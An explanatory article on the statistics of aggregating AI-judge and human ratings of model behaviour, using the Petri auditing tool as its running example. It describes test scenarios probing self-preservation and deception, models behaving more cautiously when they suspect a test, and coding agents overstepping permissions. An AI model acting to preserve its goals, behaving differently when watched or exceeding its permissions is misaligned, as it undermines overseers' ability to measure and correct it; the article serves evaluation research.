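# Reliability and validity of aggregated scores from many AI or human graders of model behaviour

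## What are aggregated scores, reliability and validity?

An aggregated score is a single number computed from many ratings. When evaluators study AI models, they usually rate the models' outputs. An evaluator collects several hundred responses from a model, has people or other AI models rate each one for harmfulness, honesty or some other property, and averages the ratings. The score can also be a majority verdict, or a rate such as the share of responses that most raters found harmful. Developers publish these scores when they release a model and use them to support claims, such as that the new model deceives its users less often than the old one.

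Whether a score can support a claim like that depends on its reliability and validity. A score is reliable if repeating the procedure with other prompts or other raters would give about the same number. It is valid if it measures the behaviour it is named after. Both ideas come from educational and psychological testing of people.

A grader is either a human rater, such as an expert or crowd worker, or a judge, which is a language model instructed to rate outputs. Several graders who rate the same outputs form a panel. An item is what they rate, usually a prompt with the model's response or a whole transcript, and a rubric is the written criteria they apply.

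### One number from start to finish

Petri is an open-source tool that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2025 to test how models behave in awkward situations. *Petri* (2025) describes a pilot run on 14 models from several companies.

A run starts from a seed instruction, which is a short plain-English description of a scenario. In one published seed, a wealth management firm asks an AI adviser for portfolio recommendations. The client files include a notice that tomorrow's update will make the adviser favour high-risk investments for every client because they bring in more fees. The adviser has access to the file with its new instructions. The scenario tests whether the AI acts to preserve its present goals.

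The seed goes to the auditor, a language model that plays every part except that of the target, the model under test. The auditor writes the system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model before a conversation), sends messages as the user, and invents software tools and their results. If an approach leads nowhere, it can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another. The target responds as it would to a real user. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the documentation of the tool's 2026 version, gives a default limit of 30 turns. A judge then reads the transcript, extracts quotations and notable moments, writes a summary from them, and scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on each of 36 dimensions (38 in the 2026 version). Some dimensions are narrow, such as "user deception" and "self-preservation". The broadest, "misaligned behavior", covers anything that might be concerning,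 and Anthropic expects reasonable people to disagree about what belongs in it.

The "misaligned behavior" figure for one target model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is an example of an aggregated score. Anthropic ran each of 111 seeds once with each of five auditor models, which produced 555 transcripts. The same five models then judged every transcript once each, which produced 2,775 scores. Their average is about 0.15 on charts that run from 0 to 1. In Anthropic's chart from the tool's announcement, GPT-5 has nearly the same score, while the worst performers, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, score between 0.42 and 0.44.

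A score of 0.15 means very little on its own. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports a later run with 181 seeds, two auditors and three judges, which gave 1,086 scores per target. It explains that the level of a score depends on what proportion of the seeds could plausibly draw out the behaviour, which is largely arbitrary. Doubling the number of scenarios that tempt a model to deceive would probably raise every deception score, even though no model had changed. Comparisons between models that went through the same seeds are more informative, so Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* advises users to look at differences between runs. Anthropic calls distilling behaviour into metrics "inherently reductive", and there is more than one way to do it. For a study of whistleblowing, in which targets reported apparent wrongdoing to outsiders, Anthropic counted only the transcripts that the judge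 had scored 9 or 10 and reported a rate.

People nevertheless rely on these numbers. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK government's AI Security Institute has made it a major part of how it tests whether models are inclined to sabotage AI research. In July 2026 Anthropic described Claude Opus 5 as its most aligned model to date on its automated behavioural audit. By then Anthropic had handed development of Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*), saying that outsiders should see the results as neutral.

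Evaluators use AI judges mostly because there are too many transcripts for one person to read. The pilot run produced 7,770, and such transcripts often run to tens of thousands of tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At half an hour per transcript, a single reader would need almost 3,900 hours, or about two years of full-time work. A crowd of human raters can also divide the work, and on subjective questions it brings in more than one opinion. Both approaches replace careful expert reading of each item with many less careful ratings, in the hope that averaging will make up for their lower quality. Anthropic does not treat the judge as a replacement for human review, and asks users to check it against a small set of transcripts they have read themselves.

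### Observed score, true score and error

The oldest formal account of reliability is classical test theory, which dates from the early twentieth century. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measurement in AI evaluation, gives its central equation:

X = T + E

X is the observed score. T, the true score, is the average that the same procedure would give over endless repetitions, and E is the amount by which this particular occasion departs from that average. Error in this sense averages out to zero and has no correlation with the true score, so the variances (the usual measure of spread) simply add: Var(X) = Var(T) + Var(E). Reliability is the share of the observed variance that comes from true scores:

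reliability = Var(T) / Var(X)

If the true scores of a batch of transcripts have a variance of 4 and the errors have a variance of 1, the reliability is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. Reliability ranges from 0, where the scores are pure noise, to 1, where repeating the grading would give exactly the same scores.

Nobody can observe T directly, but we can estimate reliability by measuring twice. Suppose the first score is T + E₁ and the second is T + E₂, with unrelated errors of the same size. The two sets of scores share only T, so their covariance equals Var(T) and their correlation equals Var(T)/Var(X), which is the reliability. In preliminary experiments, Anthropic had the same judge score each transcript twice, and the correlation was typically between 0.75 and 0.85. Under the classical model, this means roughly 15 to 25 per cent of the variance in a single score is the judge's own run-to-run noise.

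A reliability coefficient is easier to use when converted into points. The standard error of measurement is the standard deviation of the observed scores multiplied by √(1 − reliability). In Stanford AIMS Lab's example, models' scores on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 5 points and a reliability of 0.90. The standard error is about 1.6 points, so a 95 per cent interval extends about 3.2 points either side of each score. Two models less than about 3.2 points apart may swap places when someone repeats the test.

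A reliability figure depends on what varied between repetitions and what stayed fixed, so it should be reported with both. Anthropic's figure of 0.75 to 0.85 comes from running one judge again on the same transcripts, so it captures only that judge's inconsistency. With a different judge, the error would also include differences in severity between judges. Generating a new conversation from the same seed would add chance differences in how the auditor steered it. The auditor sometimes fails to set up a coherent scenario, and Meridian Labs warns that the target's scores then reflect noise.

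The name "true score" is also slightly misleading, because T is the average score a procedure would give in the long run, and that average can be wrong.

### Random error, shared error and bias

Suppose three graders rate five responses for harmfulness from 1 to 10, and suppose the correct ratings are known. The numbers are invented.

| Response | Correct rating | Grader A | Grader B | Grader C | Panel mean |
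|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 9 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| 5 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 7 |

Random error differs from one rating to the next and shrinks when an evaluator averages the ratings. Grader A rates response 1 a point too high and response 2 a point too low, which puts them in the wrong order. Grader B rates response 1 too low. The example is simplified so that these errors cancel exactly in the panel mean, which puts responses 1 and 2 in the right order.

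Bias is a systematic shift in one direction. Grader C makes the same sort of random errors as the others but also rates every response 3 points too low. Averaged over three graders, this bias lowers the panel's score for each of the five responses by 1 point, which doesn't change their ranking. The discrepancy shows up when the graders' averages are compared, since A and B both average 5.8 and C averages 2.8. If all three graders had been equally lenient, this comparison would not have revealed their bias.

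Response 4 is the most harmful of the five, but all three graders underrate its harm by a further 3 points, perhaps because it gives dangerous advice in a courteous tone. An error that several graders make on the same items is called shared error, and averaging does not reduce it. The panel therefore places response 4 level with response 3 and below response 5. Adding thirty graders who make the same error would not help. Checking whether the graders agree would not reveal the error either, since A and B are only a point apart on this response. An evaluator needs something outside the panel to find it, such as a gold label, the verdict that evaluators treat as correct when they check a grader.

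Petri's judges show at least the first two problems, random error and bias. Random error appears in the imperfect correlation between a judge's two passes over the same transcripts. The model o4-mini consistently rated transcripts as less misaligned than the other judges did, and Anthropic advises against using it as the only judge. GPT-5 gave lower misalignment scores than the other judges to three OpenAI targets (GPT-5 itself, GPT-5 mini and o4-mini) but agreed with them more closely on the remaining targets. Uniform severity doesn't bias a comparison between two models scored by the same judges, but leniency towards one developer's models biases comparisons with other developers' models. Averaging over five judges reduces any such bias from GPT-5 to a fifth but doesn't remove it. Anthropic calls the evidence that judges favour their own developer's models slight, and without gold labels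 the scores don't show whether GPT-5 was too lenient or the other judges too harsh.

Shared error is harder to demonstrate. The two Claude judges in the pilot agreed with each other more than any other pair did, which could be because they had the same blind spots or because they were the two best judges. The forum post *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises the worry that a later Claude model's evaluators may have agreed because of shared assumptions, since most of them came from the model's own family.

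### Responses or models: the object of measurement

Reliability also depends on what the scores are meant to tell apart, which measurement theorists call the object of measurement. Researchers sort transcripts by their Petri scores to find the ones worth reading, where the object is the single transcript, and average the scores to compare models, where the object is the model. The same ratings can be poor for sorting transcripts but good for comparing models.

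Average scores can rank models reliably even when the judge often ranks individual responses wrongly. Suppose a judge's random errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points. The judge will put two responses in the wrong order about 36 per cent of the time if their correct ratings differ by 1 point. Suppose also that two models' correct averages differ by 1 point, and that each model's responses vary around its average with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the same judge rates 100 independently drawn responses from each model once, the averages will be in the wrong order less than 1 per cent of the time. For answers graded right or wrong, Stanford AIMS Lab reports that a single answer has a reliability of about 0.09 as a measure of the model that gave it, yet benchmarks of a hundred items rank models stably.

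What counts as error depends on whether the scores measure responses or models. A judge scoring responses should detect variation between one model's responses. When the scores measure the model, that variation is noise, and averaging over more items reduces it, along with the judge's random errors. A stable ranking of models is therefore not evidence that the judge scored any particular transcript correctly. Judge quality still matters with many items. Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* recommends the strongest available model as judge, because a weaker judge's noise can hide real differences between targets.

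Anthropic sees some use in noisy scores for exploration. If a judge's scores vary somewhat from run to run, a group of transcripts that deserves a high rating is less likely to receive a low one every time. This argument would not apply to a published ranking.

### Repeatable and wrong

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the intended behaviour or property, such as honesty or harmfulness. This behaviour or property is called the construct. Scores that change completely each time the measurement is repeated cannot measure any construct, so validity requires some reliability, but reliability does not guarantee validity.

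Stanford AIMS Lab illustrates the difference with a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, so its readings are perfectly consistent but wrong. The panel in the table has the same defect. If its random errors cancelled on every repetition as they did the first time, the panel means would always be 3, 4, 5, 5 and 7, with the most harmful response in the wrong place each time. Reliability under the classical model would be 1, because any error that recurs counts as part of the true score.

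A score can go wrong in this way even when every grader reads the transcript correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score in Anthropic's pilot, 0.15, by a slight margin, but it also tended to speculate about whether it was being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave more cautiously than it would with real users. Its low score can then recur on every run while describing only how it behaves when tested. Anthropic acknowledged that this complicated comparisons with Sonnet 4.5 and expected scores from the more extreme scenarios, such as those on self-preservation, to be slight underestimates.

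*Petri 2.0* introduced changes intended to make the scenarios more realistic. Among Claude targets, these changes cut the measured rate of test awareness by a median of 47 per cent. Rates of misaligned behaviour stayed broadly similar for most of the models tested, which is mildly reassuring about the earlier scores. However, the developers had tuned the changes against awareness that models put into words, and they had no firm evidence about how far unspoken awareness had fallen.

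## How can many poor ratings average into a reliable score?

Averaging can remove much of the random error in ratings. Suppose a single rating has a reliability of 0.2, so that random error accounts for 80 per cent of the variance. Sorting responses by one such rating each would put many of them in the wrong place. But if the errors are independent, the average of 36 such ratings has a reliability of 0.9.

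### The Spearman-Brown formula

Under the classical model each rating is T + E, so the mean of k ratings of a response is T plus the mean of k errors. T is the same in every rating, and averaging leaves its variance alone. The sum of k independent errors has a variance of k × Var(E). Dividing a sum by k divides its variance by k², which leaves the mean error with a variance of Var(E)/k. The reliability of the mean is therefore

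R_k = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E)/k)

Let r be the reliability of a single rating, Var(T)/(Var(T) + Var(E)). Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the total variance of a single rating turns Var(T) into r and Var(E) into 1 − r. Multiplying both by k then gives the Spearman-Brown formula:

R_k = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

With r = 0.2, four ratings give 0.8/1.6, or 0.50. Sixteen give 3.2/4.0, or 0.80, and thirty-six give 7.2/8.0, or 0.90.

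The returns from adding ratings diminish quickly. The ratio of true variance to error variance is 0.25 for one of these ratings, and each further rating adds 0.25 to that ratio. The first four ratings bring reliability to 0.50. A reliability of 0.95 requires a ratio of 19, which takes 76 ratings, and 40 of those ratings are needed to go from 0.90 to 0.95.

Researchers use the formula to decide how many ratings to collect. *PainterBench* (2026), a benchmark of drawings by language models, takes its target from an earlier collection in which 50 people rated 11,075 drawings for creativity. Two people's ratings of the same drawing correlated at only 0.39, but the typical drawing had eight ratings and, by the formula, their average has a reliability of 0.84. For its own 3,000 drawings, *PainterBench* aimed for a reliability of at least 0.75. Given the bounds on single-rater reliability, that required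 12 ratings per drawing for creativity and 8 for recognisability, so it collected 12 for both.

The formula holds if the ratings are interchangeable, meaning that every grader measures the same true score with the same amount of error, and if the errors are independent. Real panels often fail the first condition. Suppose two judges' scores correlate at 0.6, so their average has a reliability of 0.75. If an evaluator adds a third judge whose scores are pure noise with the same variance, the reliability of the average falls to 0.57. The formula underestimates this as 0.43, because it uses the average correlation among the three judges, 0.2, and assumes that all three are equally reliable.

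*CoEval* (2026), a preprint on ranking language models without labelled data, found the same kind of drop when a panel gained a judge that correlated poorly with the rest. The panel's measured reliability matched the Spearman-Brown prediction to three decimals, but this is weak evidence that the formula's assumptions held. Analysts usually estimate the reliability of one rating and of the average from the same variances, so a close match is almost automatic. Li and Ni (2026) point out in *Measured or Real?* that the match is exact for the simplest version of the intraclass correlation (ICC), a common estimate of reliability.

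Judges that make the same mistakes violate the second condition, and the formula then counts their shared mistakes as agreement on the truth. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that one nine-judge panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes.

### The principle of aggregation

Charles Spearman and William Brown published the formula separately in 1910, and both were studying correlations between mental abilities. Brown (1910), in *Some Experimental Results in the Correlation of Mental Abilities*, wanted to know how closely very simple abilities were related in people of similar training and background. Spearman (1910), in *Correlation Calculated from Faulty Data*, was looking for ways to deal with accidental measurement errors, such as taking more measurements. The formula became the standard way in educational testing to predict how much more reliable a longer test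 would be.

Personality psychologists later applied the same reasoning to behaviour. In 1968 Walter Mischel pointed out that measures of a trait taken in different situations rarely correlated above about 0.3. Many readers concluded that stable traits explain little of what people do. Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that a single act, like a single test item, contains too much error to show stability. In his studies, people's behaviour and feelings on one day were poor predictors of their behaviour and feelings on another, but averages over many days were far more stable.

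J. Philippe Rushton, Charles Brainerd and Michael Pressley called this the "principle of aggregation" in *Behavioral Development and Construct Validity* (1983). One of their examples came from tests that Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave to thousands of American schoolchildren in the 1920s. Pairs of altruism tests correlated at only about 0.2 on average, but a battery of five correlated at about 0.6 with the children's reputation for altruism among their teachers and classmates. By the Spearman-Brown formula, five tests that correlate at 0.2 have a combined reliability of 0.56.

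A model's response to one prompt is a single act in this sense, and the principle explains why benchmarks produce stable rankings from individually unreliable answers. But the principle concerns averages, so a good estimate of how often a model deceives doesn't let anyone predict its next answer.

The choice of observations to average also matters. Mischel and Philip Peake argued in 1982 that observing the same behaviour on more occasions made its average more stable over time but hardly raised its correlation with behaviour in other situations. Similarly, an evaluator who runs one prompt a hundred times gets a precise estimate of the model's behaviour on that prompt, but this estimate may be a poor guide to its behaviour on other prompts.

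### Majority votes

Graders often return verdicts, such as "harmful" or "not harmful", and evaluators combine them by majority vote. The mathematics for this case goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who in 1785 studied how likely a jury or assembly is to decide correctly. His jury theorem applies to an odd number of voters who choose between two options, vote independently and each have the same probability p of being right. If p is above one half, the majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its probability of being right approaches 1 as the group grows, but if p is below one half, that probability approaches 0.

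Suppose each grader is right 70 per cent of the time. With three graders, the majority is right if all three are right, which has probability 0.7³ = 0.343, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.784. This rises to 0.837 with five graders, 0.901 with nine and about 0.98 with twenty-five.

Adding graders makes a wrong verdict more likely when each one is more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose a response gives dangerous advice so politely that each grader has only a 40 per cent chance of recognising it as harmful. A majority of three graders is right 35 per cent of the time, and a majority of nine only 27 per cent.

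Graders who are right 70 per cent of the time may be nearly always right on easy items and usually wrong on some hard ones. Voting then improves verdicts on items where each grader is more likely right than wrong, and worsens them on the others. An evaluator therefore can't predict from overall accuracy alone how much a larger panel would help.

### How unreliability weakens correlations

Evaluators often check a score against something outside the panel, such as expert ratings or complaints from users. Random error lowers the correlation they find. Suppose X is the panel's score, Y is the outside criterion, and the errors in the two are unrelated to each other and to the true scores. The errors then add nothing to the covariance of X and Y, but they make both more spread out. A correlation is a covariance divided by the two standard deviations, so it shrinks:

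observed correlation = true correlation × √(R_X × R_Y)

Here R_X and R_Y are the two reliabilities, and the true correlation is the correlation between the true scores. Spearman introduced this attenuation formula in 1904 (Traub, *Classical Test Theory in Historical Perspective*). Since a true correlation cannot exceed 1, a score with reliability R_X cannot be expected to correlate above √R_X, even with a perfectly measured criterion. The table applies this to ratings with a single-rating reliability of 0.2.

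| Ratings averaged | Reliability | Highest expected correlation with an error-free criterion | Observed correlation if the true one is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| 36 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.57 |

Averaging raises the correlation with the criterion by reducing random error. In the last column the correlation more than doubles, but it could not exceed 0.6 with any number of ratings. That limit is the correlation between the criterion and the graders' long-run average score, which still includes any mistakes they make consistently.

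Rating each response more often reduces the weakening of a correlation by rating error, but rating more responses does not. George Udny Yule's textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* makes the general point that "no mere increase in the number of observations" can lessen the loss. An evaluator who rates 10,000 responses once each, instead of 100, gets a more precise estimate of the same weakened correlation. More responses do help when the evaluator is measuring the model, because each response is then another measurement of that model.

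The cap also applies when human ratings are the criterion. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), an audit of AI judges on work tasks from different occupations, compares the judges with workers' ratings averaged by occupation. When the workers were repeatedly split at random into two halves, the halves' occupation averages had a median correlation of only 0.049. The Spearman-Brown formula with k = 2 turns this into a reliability of 0.093 for all the workers together. Even a perfect judge of the occupations' true scores might therefore correlate with the workers' averages at no more than the square root of 0.093, about 0.30. A judge with a correlation of 0.25 would look poor but might be close to that limit.

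The cap of 0.30 is uncertain because the reported interval for the correlation between the halves runs from 0.010 to 0.087, which puts the cap between about 0.14 and 0.40. The audit presents the cap as context that depends on the model's assumptions. When its researchers grouped the same kind of ratings into broader job families, the estimated reliability was 0.731, which would allow a correlation of about 0.85.

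The attenuation formula can also be reversed, by dividing an observed correlation by √(R_X × R_Y) to estimate what it would have been without random error. Li and Ni show that this correction can fail badly when the reliabilities are low. For each of 100 image classes, they correlated two measures of how difficult training images are for a neural network, averaging each measure over two training runs. In 70 classes, the corrected correlation was above 1 in magnitude, which is impossible for a real correlation, and the largest was about 24,000. Some of the estimated reliabilities were close to zero, and dividing by a tiny, uncertain number produces enormous results. Li and Ni propose correcting only if both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then using the upper end of each one's confidence interval in the divisor.

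The correction also fails if the two measures' errors are correlated. In the same experiment, the errors of two difficulty measures from one training run correlated at 0.28, which inflates the observed correlation between the measures. AI judges could produce the same effect when they score a transcript on dozens of dimensions in one pass, as Petri's judges do. If a judge is harsh on one pass, several scores might drop together and make the behaviours look more closely related than they are. Scoring each dimension in a separate pass would avoid this, but any harshness the judge shows on every pass would remain.

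### Fifty runs of the same judge

The cheapest way to get more ratings is to run the same judge again. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, a single-author preprint, Yagubyan (2026) measured how much this helps, using 29 questions and two small OpenAI judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. Each question had two responses of similar quality, to make the test hard. Each judge compared each pair 50 times and scored every response 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10.

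For each question, Yagubyan's flip rate is the share of a judge's 50 comparisons that differed from its most common verdict. The rate averaged 13.6 per cent, but the instability was concentrated in a minority of questions. The median was 4 per cent for one judge and 6 per cent for the other, while each judge had eight questions above 20 per cent. The highest rate was 56 per cent, for GPT-4.1-mini on a reasoning question. A rate above 50 per cent is possible because the judge could also declare a tie.

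For the scores from 1 to 10, the ICC of a single run was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. By the Spearman-Brown formula, averaging five runs would raise these to about 0.87 and 0.94. The single-run coefficients are low partly because the responses were similar in quality. Both sets averaged more than 9 out of 10, which left little true variance for the judges to detect. The same noise would give a higher ICC on responses that ranged from terrible to excellent.

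To see how many comparisons a stable verdict needs, Yagubyan drew random samples from the 50 and checked how often a sample's majority matched the majority of all 50. A single comparison matched 86.6 per cent of the time. Reaching 90 per cent took about three comparisons, and reaching 95 per cent took eleven. Twenty comparisons gave about 97 per cent, and adding more helped little. The 15 harder questions, those with flip rates of at least 10 per cent, needed 15 comparisons to reach 90 per cent, and 50 were not enough to reach 95 per cent.

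These percentages measure how well a few runs predict the judge's own majority verdict. Yagubyan describes departures from that majority as "incorrect outcomes", but the study has no gold labels, so the majority may be wrong. In Condorcet's theorem, each run is a vote, and p is the judge's probability of giving the correct verdict on this question. If the judge prefers the worse response on 80 per cent of runs, p is 0.2, and a majority of nine runs is right only about 2 per cent of the time. Repeated runs remove the judge's run-to-run noise but leave the verdict it gives most often, even if that verdict is wrong.

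Even after 50 comparisons each, the two judges in this study had the same majority verdict on only 22 of the 29 questions. Yagubyan also reworded the judges' instructions without changing their meaning and tested both versions on ten questions, with 20 runs per version. The majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Some of these differences probably come from nearly tied questions, but run-to-run noise alone does not easily explain why the judges disagreed on about a quarter of the questions.

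Setting the temperature to 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's choice of words, cut the average flip rate from 13.3 to 2.8 per cent for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9 to 7.9 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini. When a judge gives almost exactly the same verdicts each time, repeating its ratings adds almost no information. Both judges are old and small by current standards, so the exact rates may not carry over to newer models.

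### Projecting the reliability of five judges

Evaluators can also apply the Spearman-Brown formula to panels of different judges. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used five judges from different model families to score how well models give emotional support. The scores of the main judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, correlated with those of the other four at between 0.473 (DeepSeek-V3.2) and 0.633 (Qwen3.5-397B), with an average of 0.565. Entering that average in the formula gives a reliability of about 0.87 for the five together. The preprint reports roughly 0.84 to 0.87.

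Huang and colleagues call the projection an upper-bound estimate. The formula requires interchangeable judges, but they deliberately chose judges that differed. The average also covers only the four pairs that include Claude, out of ten possible pairs, and the other judges may agree less with one another than with Claude. They did on a separate set of 74 conversations between people, scored by four of the judges, where the pairs that included Claude correlated at 0.80 on average and the remaining pairs at 0.71. In that case, using all six pairs instead of Claude's three lowers the projected reliability of the four judges only from 0.94 to 0.93. Errors that the judges share would be a more serious problem, because they raise the correlations in every pair.

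For five runs of Claude alone, the same preprint projects a reliability of 0.984, based on a correlation of 0.924 between single runs. This is higher than the figure for five different judges, but it measures only how closely Claude would reproduce its own average. The typical spread between Claude's repeated scores was 0.095 points, while the spread between the five judges was 1.439 points, about fifteen times as much. Averaging more runs of Claude would reduce only the error from its own run-to-run variation.

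## How is agreement between graders measured?

The Spearman-Brown formula starts from a measure of how closely graders agree. The simplest is percent agreement, the share of responses on which two graders give the same verdict. But two graders who call almost everything harmless will agree on most responses even if neither has read them. Several coefficients correct for this chance agreement, but they define chance differently, so two of the most popular can give 0.29 and 0.91 for the same ratings when harm is rare.

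### Two graders and a rare harm

Suppose two graders read the same 1,000 responses. Each flags 60 of them as harmful, and they give the same verdict on 920.

| | B flags | B does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| A does not flag | 40 | 900 | 940 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

Percent agreement is 92 per cent. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, compares this with the agreement we would expect if each grader kept the same flagging rate but handed out the flags at random:

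κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Two graders who each flagged 6 per cent of responses at random would both flag a given response with probability 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.0036, and neither would flag it with probability 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.8836. Chance agreement is therefore 88.7 per cent. The real graders' agreement is 3.3 points higher, out of a possible 11.3, so kappa is about 0.29. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance agreement, and a negative value means agreement below chance.

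If each grader had flagged half of the responses, chance agreement would have been 50 per cent, and the same 92 per cent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.84. Researchers often describe kappas with the labels Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, listed in *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*. On that scale, 0.29 is "fair" (0.21 to 0.40) and 0.84 is "almost perfect" (above 0.80). Landis and Koch acknowledged that the boundaries were arbitrary.

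The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC1, a coefficient with the same form as kappa but a different estimate of chance agreement. For two labels, that estimate is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of responses that the graders flag. In the example, this is 2 × 0.06 × 0.94, or 0.113, and AC1 is (0.920 − 0.113)/(1 − 0.113), or 0.91.

### Kappa or AC1?

Kappa can be low even when graders almost always agree, a problem statisticians have known about since at least 1990 and call the kappa paradox. Defenders of AC1 argue that kappa overestimates chance agreement. Most of the 900 responses that neither grader flagged were probably easy, and the graders agreed on them because they could see that nothing was wrong. Kappa counts nearly all of that agreement as something guessing could have produced. AC1's chance term cannot exceed 50 per cent, and it falls as one label becomes more dominant.

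Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, recommend using AC1 in every case. They had three evaluators classify 57 clinical trials. All three agreed on whether a trial had randomised individuals or whole communities for 84 per cent of the trials, yet kappa was 0.04 and AC1 was 0.88. The two coefficients were nearly equal, at 0.74 and 0.75, on a question where neither answer dominated.

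AC1 can be high even when graders pay no attention to the responses. Two graders who each flag 6 per cent of responses at random would agree 88.7 per cent of the time and get an AC1 of 0.87. If one of them is replaced by a grader who never flags anything, agreement rises to 94 per cent and AC1 rises to 0.94, although kappa is 0.

This happened in the clinical trials, where ratings of trial design had an AC1 of 0.78 and a kappa of 0.23. Zec and colleagues explain that their evaluators lacked the expertise to tell the less common designs from the usual one. Someone running an evaluation would want to know about such a failure, and only kappa was low enough to suggest it.

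The same dispute affects how researchers read agreement on AI behaviour. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their permissions, compared an AI judge, Gemini 3 Flash, with human annotators. Kappa was 0.85 for violations that involved reading files, but −0.01 for damage to the environment and −0.02 for exhausting resources. The preprint attributes the near-zero figures to the kappa paradox, since agents rarely committed those violations. However, two graders who each flag 1 per cent of cases and never flag the same one also have a kappa of −0.01, even though they agree on 98 per cent of cases. A kappa that low suggests that the judge and the humans rarely picked out the same violations, which the benchmark is meant to detect.

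Kappa is hard to compare across datasets because it depends on how common harmful responses are, as well as on the graders' skill. Suppose two graders each catch 90 per cent of harmful responses and wrongly flag 5 per cent of harmless ones, with independent errors. Their kappa is 0.72 if half of the responses are harmful, but 0.23 if only 2 per cent are. The lower kappa partly reflects that only about a quarter of each grader's flags are correct in the second batch, but it does not mean that the graders were less skilled. Kappa is also imprecise when there are few positive cases. For the 57 trials, the confidence interval around 0.04 ran from −1 to 1.

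In safety ratings, the rare label is usually the important one, so kappa is more informative than AC1, which is easily misread as reassuring. A table of the four counts is better than either. In the worked example, the table shows that when one grader flags a response, the other flags it only a third of the time. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which collects AI harms from social media posts, reports percent agreement, kappa and AC1 because kappa was exactly 0 wherever one annotator had chosen the same label throughout. *Whose Safety?* (2026), in which two models labelled research papers, omits kappa for one group because every paper in it had the same label by design. Chance agreement is then 100 per cent, and the formula for kappa divides by zero.

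The Landis and Koch labels for kappa do not apply to AC1. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that AC1 and kappa values are not comparable, so an AC1 of 0.91 cannot be called "almost perfect" agreement the way a kappa of 0.91 can.

### Larger panels and finer scales

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two graders, and Fleiss' kappa extends it to any number of graders by counting the pairs that agree. If two of three graders flag a response, one of the three pairs agrees, so agreement on that response is one third. Fleiss' kappa averages this figure over all responses and corrects for chance agreement using the overall share of each label. Gwet, in *Large Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa*, argues that the margin of error researchers usually use for Fleiss' kappa is invalid.

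Ordered ratings need a coefficient that distinguishes a near miss from a large disagreement. Plain kappa treats ratings of 4 and 5 as just as different as ratings of 1 and 5. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for being close, and Gwet's AC2 does the same for AC1. Krippendorff's alpha handles categories, ordered ratings and numerical scores, with any number of graders and with missing ratings:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

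D_o is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and D_e is the average disagreement between ratings paired at random from the whole dataset. With numerical scores, disagreement is the squared difference between two ratings, so a gap of 3 points counts nine times as much as a gap of 1.

| Coefficient | Suitable ratings | Graders | Value in the worked example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Categories | Two, or the average over pairs | 0.92 |
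| Cohen's kappa | Categories, or ordered ratings if weighted | Two | 0.29 |
| Fleiss' kappa | Categories | Two or more | 0.29 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any, including incomplete data | Two or more | 0.29 |
| Gwet's AC1 (AC2 for ordered ratings) | Categories | Two or more | 0.91 |
| ICC of a single rating | Numerical scores | Two or more | 0.29 |
| ICC of the average | Numerical scores | Two or more | 0.45 |

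In the last two rows, a flag counts as 1 and no flag as 0. Fleiss' kappa, alpha and the single-rating ICC match Cohen's kappa here because both graders flag at the same rate.

Researchers conventionally treat an alpha above 0.67 as acceptable and one above 0.80 as good. *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark of language models for public administration, had three judges score 200 outputs for each of its measures. Only the factual correctness of answers to questions reached the lower threshold, with an alpha of 0.68. Factual correctness of summaries had an alpha of 0.55. These figures describe how well one judge's rating can stand in for another's. If three judges' ratings each had a reliability of 0.55 and their errors were independent, the average of the three would have a reliability of about 0.79 by the Spearman-Brown formula.

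Alpha can also be low because some judges are stricter than others. If one judge always scores 3 points below another, their correlation is 1, but each gap counts as disagreement in alpha. Comparing alpha with a rank correlation helps distinguish differences in strictness from disagreement about which responses are worse.

### The ICC of one rating and of an average

The intraclass correlation treats each numerical score as the sum of an overall mean, an effect of the item, an effect of the grader's severity and a residual. The ICC is then the share of the variance that comes from the items. In the version that counts severity differences as error, with V for variance and k for the number of graders:

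ICC of a single rating = V_item / (V_item + V_grader + V_residual)

ICC of the average = V_item / (V_item + (V_grader + V_residual)/k)

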